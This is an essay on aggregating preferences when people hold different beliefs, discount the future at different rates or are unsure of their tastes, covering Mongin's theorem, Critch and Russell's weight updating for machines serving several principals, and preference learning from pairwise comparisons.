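Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem becomes an impossibility result when people have different beliefs. Mongin and Pivato state the result for two people. Suppose Ann, Bob and society all satisfy Savage's axioms, society satisfies strong ex ante Pareto, and Ann and Bob rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. If Ann and Bob have different utility functions, they must have identical probabilities. People with different tastes usually have different beliefs too, so society can't normally meet these conditions.

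To see why, suppose it will either rain or stay dry. Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.6 and Bob thinks it is 0.4. As in Harsanyi's theorem, ex ante Pareto makes society's expected utility a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's, and we can choose units that make both weights 1. Let q be society's probability of rain. For a prospect that yields x if it rains and y if it stays dry, and leaving out the constant,

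qW(x) + (1 − q)W(y) = 0.6u₁(x) + 0.4u₁(y) + 0.4u₂(x) + 0.6u₂(y).

If x varies and y is fixed, W must change in line with 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂, which gives Ann more weight. If y varies and x is fixed, W must change in line with 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, which gives Bob more weight. But W is a single function that ranks outcomes the same way whatever the weather, so it can't match both sums. The conflict disappears if Ann and Bob have the same probabilities, which gives Harsanyi's sum. It also disappears if they have the same utilities, and society's probability is then an average of theirs.

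Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility remains even if we give up independence by replacing the sure-thing principle with state dominance. Letting W depend on the state would remove the contradiction, and it is sometimes reasonable. For example, if climate change had almost destroyed life on earth, society might no longer care how income was divided. But if W depended on the state, society's choices would no longer determine a unique probability, so we couldn't treat q as society's belief.

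When people's beliefs agree, a utilitarian can respect every unanimous preference and an egalitarian can't. The weighted sum loses this advantage when beliefs differ, because a utilitarian who wants society to satisfy Savage's axioms then has to override some unanimous preferences too.

### Bets that both people accept

Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 50 and can bet on the weather. Ann wins if it rains and Bob wins if it stays dry. The table compares two bets.

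| | Utilities of winner and loser | Each person's expected utility | The same at agreed even odds | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 50, 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 14.14 |
| Wasteful bet | 70, 28 | 53.2 | 49 | 98 | 13.66 |
| Productive bet | 75, 28 | 56.2 | 51.5 | 103 | 13.95 |

Ann and Bob accept the wasteful bet only because they disagree about the odds. If they shared any probability of rain, their expected utilities would add up to 98, so at least one of them would refuse. Mongin called such agreement *spurious unanimity*, because people reach the same ranking for incompatible reasons. (Mongin and Pivato illustrate it with a bet in which the winner gains 20 and the loser loses 10. Each person then expects to gain 8, but this isn't an ideal example, because each would still expect to gain 5 if they agreed on even odds.)

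Unanimity carries less weight here because it depends on factual beliefs as well as tastes. Society may have good reason to accept Ann's view of what is good for her, but that is not a reason to accept her beliefs about the weather. Both the utilitarian and the egalitarian can therefore reasonably refuse the wasteful bet.

The productive bet is different because Ann and Bob would both accept it at even odds. Maximizing the plain sum also means accepting it, but maximizing the sum of square roots means refusing it. An egalitarian who refuses it can't justify doing so by their disagreement about the weather, and has to defend overriding ex ante Pareto on the same grounds as when beliefs agree.

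Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that ex ante Pareto should apply only to prospects that depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. This excludes bets on the weather but keeps coin flips. If the other assumptions stay the same, society's utility for outcomes is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. This restriction does little for egalitarians. The only chance event in either B (coin flip) or D (equal share) is the toss of a fair coin, whose probabilities everyone agrees on, so society must still be indifferent between them.

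Even the restricted principle can go wrong when people have private information. We can illustrate Mongin and Pivato's objection with a parcel that is in the left, middle or right room, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. Ann learns that it isn't in the right room, and Bob learns that it isn't in the left one. Each now thinks there is about a 96% chance that it's in one of the outer rooms. Because they agree, under the restricted principle society should bet on the outer rooms. But anyone who knows what both have learned can work out that the parcel is in the middle. An AI system that talks to both might be the only one to know this.

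One response is to set aside people's forecasts and have society judge outcomes by its own probabilities. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse object that an outcome under one description is an uncertain prospect under a finer one. Ann's 70, for instance, might be her expected utility from a harvest she hasn't sold yet. They describe a case in which society's preference between two options keeps reversing as it refines its descriptions. This is particularly awkward for an ex post egalitarian, who needs some point at which people's utility levels are final.

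### Weights that follow the better forecaster

Another way out is to keep ex ante Pareto and let the weights change. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, develop this approach for a machine with several principals. In their example, which we adapt to Ann and Bob, a robot has to divide a cake. Each gets utility 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Ann is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

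Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Ann if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting the cake, so both prefer this bet. A robot that sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out the bet. If each person has more than a third of the total weight, it splits the cake. If one has less than a third, it gives the whole cake to the other, whatever its colour.

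Critch and Russell prove that a *Pareto optimal* policy, one that no other policy can improve on for one principal without making another worse off, must do two things:

- It evaluates each principal's expected utility using that principal's own beliefs.
- It multiplies each principal's initial weight by the probability that they gave to what the machine has since observed.

If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Ann the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If Ann and Bob have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The weights also shifted in the proof of Mongin's theorem, towards Ann in rain and towards Bob in dry weather. That shift contradicted Savage's axioms, which required society to rank outcomes in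 the same way in both states.

The proof uses an imaginary coin. If it lands heads, the world works as Ann believes and only her utility counts. If it lands tails, the world works as Bob believes and only his utility counts. A policy that is best in this imaginary world also maximises a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. Bayes' rule updates the odds of heads as evidence comes in. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) acknowledges that the result is a little counterintuitive, because the machine gives more weight to the wishes of whoever predicts more accurately.

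This can increase inequality. The bet leaves one person with 30 and the other with 0, when they could have had 20 each. The sum of final utilities also falls, from 40 to 30. An ex ante egalitarian who lets people use their own probabilities will still approve of the bet, because both people expect 27, which is equal and higher than 20.

Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose the robot divides a hundred cakes, each with a 90% chance of being red, as Ann believes, and Bob never changes his forecast. Each red cake multiplies Ann's weight relative to Bob's by 9, and each green one divides it by 9. Ann gets the whole cake whenever the robot has seen more red cakes than green ones, which on average happens for more than 99 of the hundred. Repeated coin flips brought Ann and Bob closer together because their luck varied, but Bob's forecasts are wrong in the same way every time. If he learned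 from his mistakes, the weights would stop moving once his forecasts matched Ann's, but he wouldn't recover the weight he had lost. If richer people have better information, such a system will tend to shift weight towards them.

Critch and Russell want such policies because principals who find a shared system unattractive may build separate ones, which between countries could lead to an arms race. A robot that always splits the cake offers Ann and Bob each 7 less than they think they could have. But Critch notes that a Pareto optimal policy may still be unacceptable, because it can ignore one principal completely. People may also have a reason to misreport their beliefs. The theorem assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so it doesn't cover people who would change their minds if they shared what they knew.

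### Principals who discount the future differently

Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 per day values a benefit tomorrow at 90% of the same benefit today. Pitis proves that different discount factors cause a problem much like the one that different probabilities cause.

The theorem shows that no social ranking meets both Harsanyi's premises and four further requirements. The first is *dynamic consistency*, meaning that today's preferences about what to do tomorrow must match tomorrow's preferences. The others are that the rule for forming the ranking work for any combination of individual preferences, that everyone's preferences count, and that the ranking of future plans not depend on the past.

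The proof compares two ways of evaluating what happens from tomorrow onwards. Let Ann and Bob have weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and let society's discount factor be γ. If we discount each person's future utility by their own factor and then add, the weights on the future are w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. If we add first and then discount by society's factor, they are w₁γ and w₂γ. Dynamic consistency requires the two sets of weights to agree, so γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ.

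Pitis illustrates this with a procrastinator who is torn between work and play. The two objectives could also belong to two people, Ann and Bob, who share a machine that can do one job a day. Ann's job gives her 0.5, and her discount factor is 0.5. Bob's job gives him 0.3, and his discount factor is 0.9.

| Plan | Value to Ann | Value to Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's job every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
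| Bob's job every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Ann's job once, then Bob's | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Ann's job twice, then Bob's | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The machine does best by doing Ann's job today and Bob's from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it does Ann's job again and postpones Bob's by another day. If this continues, it never does Bob's job and ends up with 1.00, the lowest sum in the table.

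Multiplying each person's weight by their discount factor every day fixes this. On the second day, Ann's weight is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9. Switching to Bob's job now scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while doing Ann's job once more scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the machine keeps to its plan. It needs to store only one additional number per person.

An egalitarian objective can have the same problem. Suppose the machine maximises the smaller of the two values. Any plan that starts with Bob's job gives Ann at most 0.5, so the machine starts with hers. Its best plan is to do her job for ten days and then Bob's on almost every day after that, which is worth about 1 to each of them. The next morning it makes the same choice, planning another ten days of Ann's job. Bob gets nothing, which is the worst possible result under maximin. Maximising the product of the two values fails in the same way.

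The machine could avoid this by evaluating every plan as of the first day, but it would then have to keep a record of the benefits people have already received. The repaired sum doesn't require that record, because past benefits add the same amount to every remaining plan.

Consistency also disadvantages Ann, whichever objective the machine uses. Under the repaired sum, her weight falls to less than 0.3% of Bob's after ten days. The maximin plan treats them equally as judged on the first day, but it does her job on very few days after the tenth. Ann hardly cared about those days when the machine made its plan, but may care about them a great deal when they arrive.

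Pitis argues that the first day's preferences should not decide everything, and suggests *historical discounting* as a compromise. Each day, the machine mixes its inherited weights with fresh ones. In a variant of the example, Ann gradually becomes as patient as Bob and wants her job done only every tenth day. If the inherited weights make up 90% of the mixture, the machine does Ann's job once, then Bob's for 14 days, and after that Ann's every tenth day. By the first day's standards this plan is worth 3.105, slightly less than the 3.200 from ignoring her new preferences. Someone who cares how people fare at each point in their lives may well think this small departure from consistency worthwhile.

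### What one comparison per person can't reveal

Developers rarely know people's utilities and often have only comparisons between pairs of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what developers can learn from such data.

In their example, answer y gives everyone a utility of 2, while answer y′ gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. Average utility is 2 either way, so a plain sum ranks the two answers equally. Nash welfare and maximin both rank y higher.

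If each user compares the two answers once, half choose y and half choose y′. Suppose instead that y′ gives everyone 2 while y gives half the users 3 and half 1. An egalitarian should now choose y′, but the votes are still evenly split. They would also be evenly split if everyone were indifferent and chose at random. So an egalitarian can't work out from the votes which answer to choose. A utilitarian doesn't need to know which case holds, because the two answers have equal averages in all three.

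Halpern and colleagues report that two research groups, led by Chidambaram and Ge, found the same problem in more structured models. Even if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as its length or tone, one comparison per person isn't enough to determine which of two answers is better under a more egalitarian objective.

A utilitarian faces a milder version of the problem. Votes don't fully show how much people care, but a rule based on them can still guarantee part of the best average utility. Halpern and colleagues assume utilities between 0 and 1 and the standard model of noisy choice, in which a parameter η measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. When η is large, standard reward learning can fall short of the best average by a factor of about η or more, while the best possible rule falls short by at most a factor of about η/2.

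The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more reliably, because their mistakes carry information about how strong their preferences are. People who barely prefer an answer often choose the other one, so a close vote can indicate weak preferences.

The rule with the best guarantee chooses a *maximal lottery*, a random choice of answers that does at least as well as any other in majority comparisons. If the votes for y and y′ are evenly split, every lottery between them qualifies, so the rule doesn't help an egalitarian choose. An egalitarian could hedge by picking between the two answers at random, and the worse-off half of the users would then expect 1.5, whichever answer was the unequal one.

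We can learn much more by asking each person a second question. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between short, medium and long answers. In another, half the people gain 3 units of utility with each step towards shorter answers, and the other half gain 3 with each step towards longer ones. Any one comparison splits evenly in both populations. But if we ask each person to compare short with medium and then medium with long, about 91% of the divided population will choose the shorter answer both times or the longer answer both times, assuming a standard amount of noise, compared with 50% of the indifferent population.

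According to Halpern and colleagues, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the full distribution of preferences in these models. Developers can then optimise any welfare function. In another model, asking people to choose the best of three answers has much the same effect. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

However, an egalitarian needs to know levels of utility, and people's choices alone don't reveal them, because adding a constant to all of a person's utilities leaves their choices unchanged. The two populations in the example with y and y′ differ only by such constants. We get the second from the first by subtracting 1 from both utilities of everyone who prefers y′ and adding 1 to both utilities of everyone who prefers y. In the models with known features, the levels come from the assumption that utility is a weighted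 sum of the features, with no separate constant for each person. If that assumption is wrong, an egalitarian system may give priority to the wrong people however many questions it asks, an error that can't arise when the system maximizes a plain sum.

### When people don't know what they prefer

Asking people more questions helps only if they can answer them. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) studies people who agree on the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. Each person has a set of utility functions and ranks one prospect at least as high as another only if every function in the set does. Otherwise, the person reserves judgment, and society may also reserve judgment.

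They propose a condition called Pareto*: if nobody considers one prospect at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. Suppose that Ann prefers a medium answer to a long one and Bob can't rank the two. The usual Pareto condition doesn't apply, but Pareto* prevents society from ranking the long answer at least as high as the medium one.

Kurata and Nakamura assume that there is at least one pair of outcomes that everyone is sure how to rank. They prove that Pareto* then holds exactly when society's set contains a weighted sum for every way of choosing one utility function from each person's set. If Ann and Bob each have two utility functions in mind, society's set must include a weighted sum for each of the four combinations. An AI system that followed this rule couldn't discard an interpretation of what its users want just because it was inconvenient.

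So weighted sums return when people agree about the odds, even if they are unsure of their tastes. But Pareto* doesn't require *every* function in society's set to be a weighted sum. Suppose Ann and Bob know their own utilities, and society's set contains their average utility, Fleurbaey's square-root equivalent and all mixtures of the two. Society then ranks D above B, because the two options have the same average utility and D has the higher square-root equivalent. Society also never ranks an option at least as high as one that everyone prefers to it.

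This is more than an egalitarian could have with a complete ranking. It still violates the usual Pareto condition, because Ann and Bob are indifferent between B and D. It also gives up completeness. B has a higher average than 0.4 for each person but a lower square-root equivalent, so society does not rank the two, and a system that has to choose between them needs a further rule.
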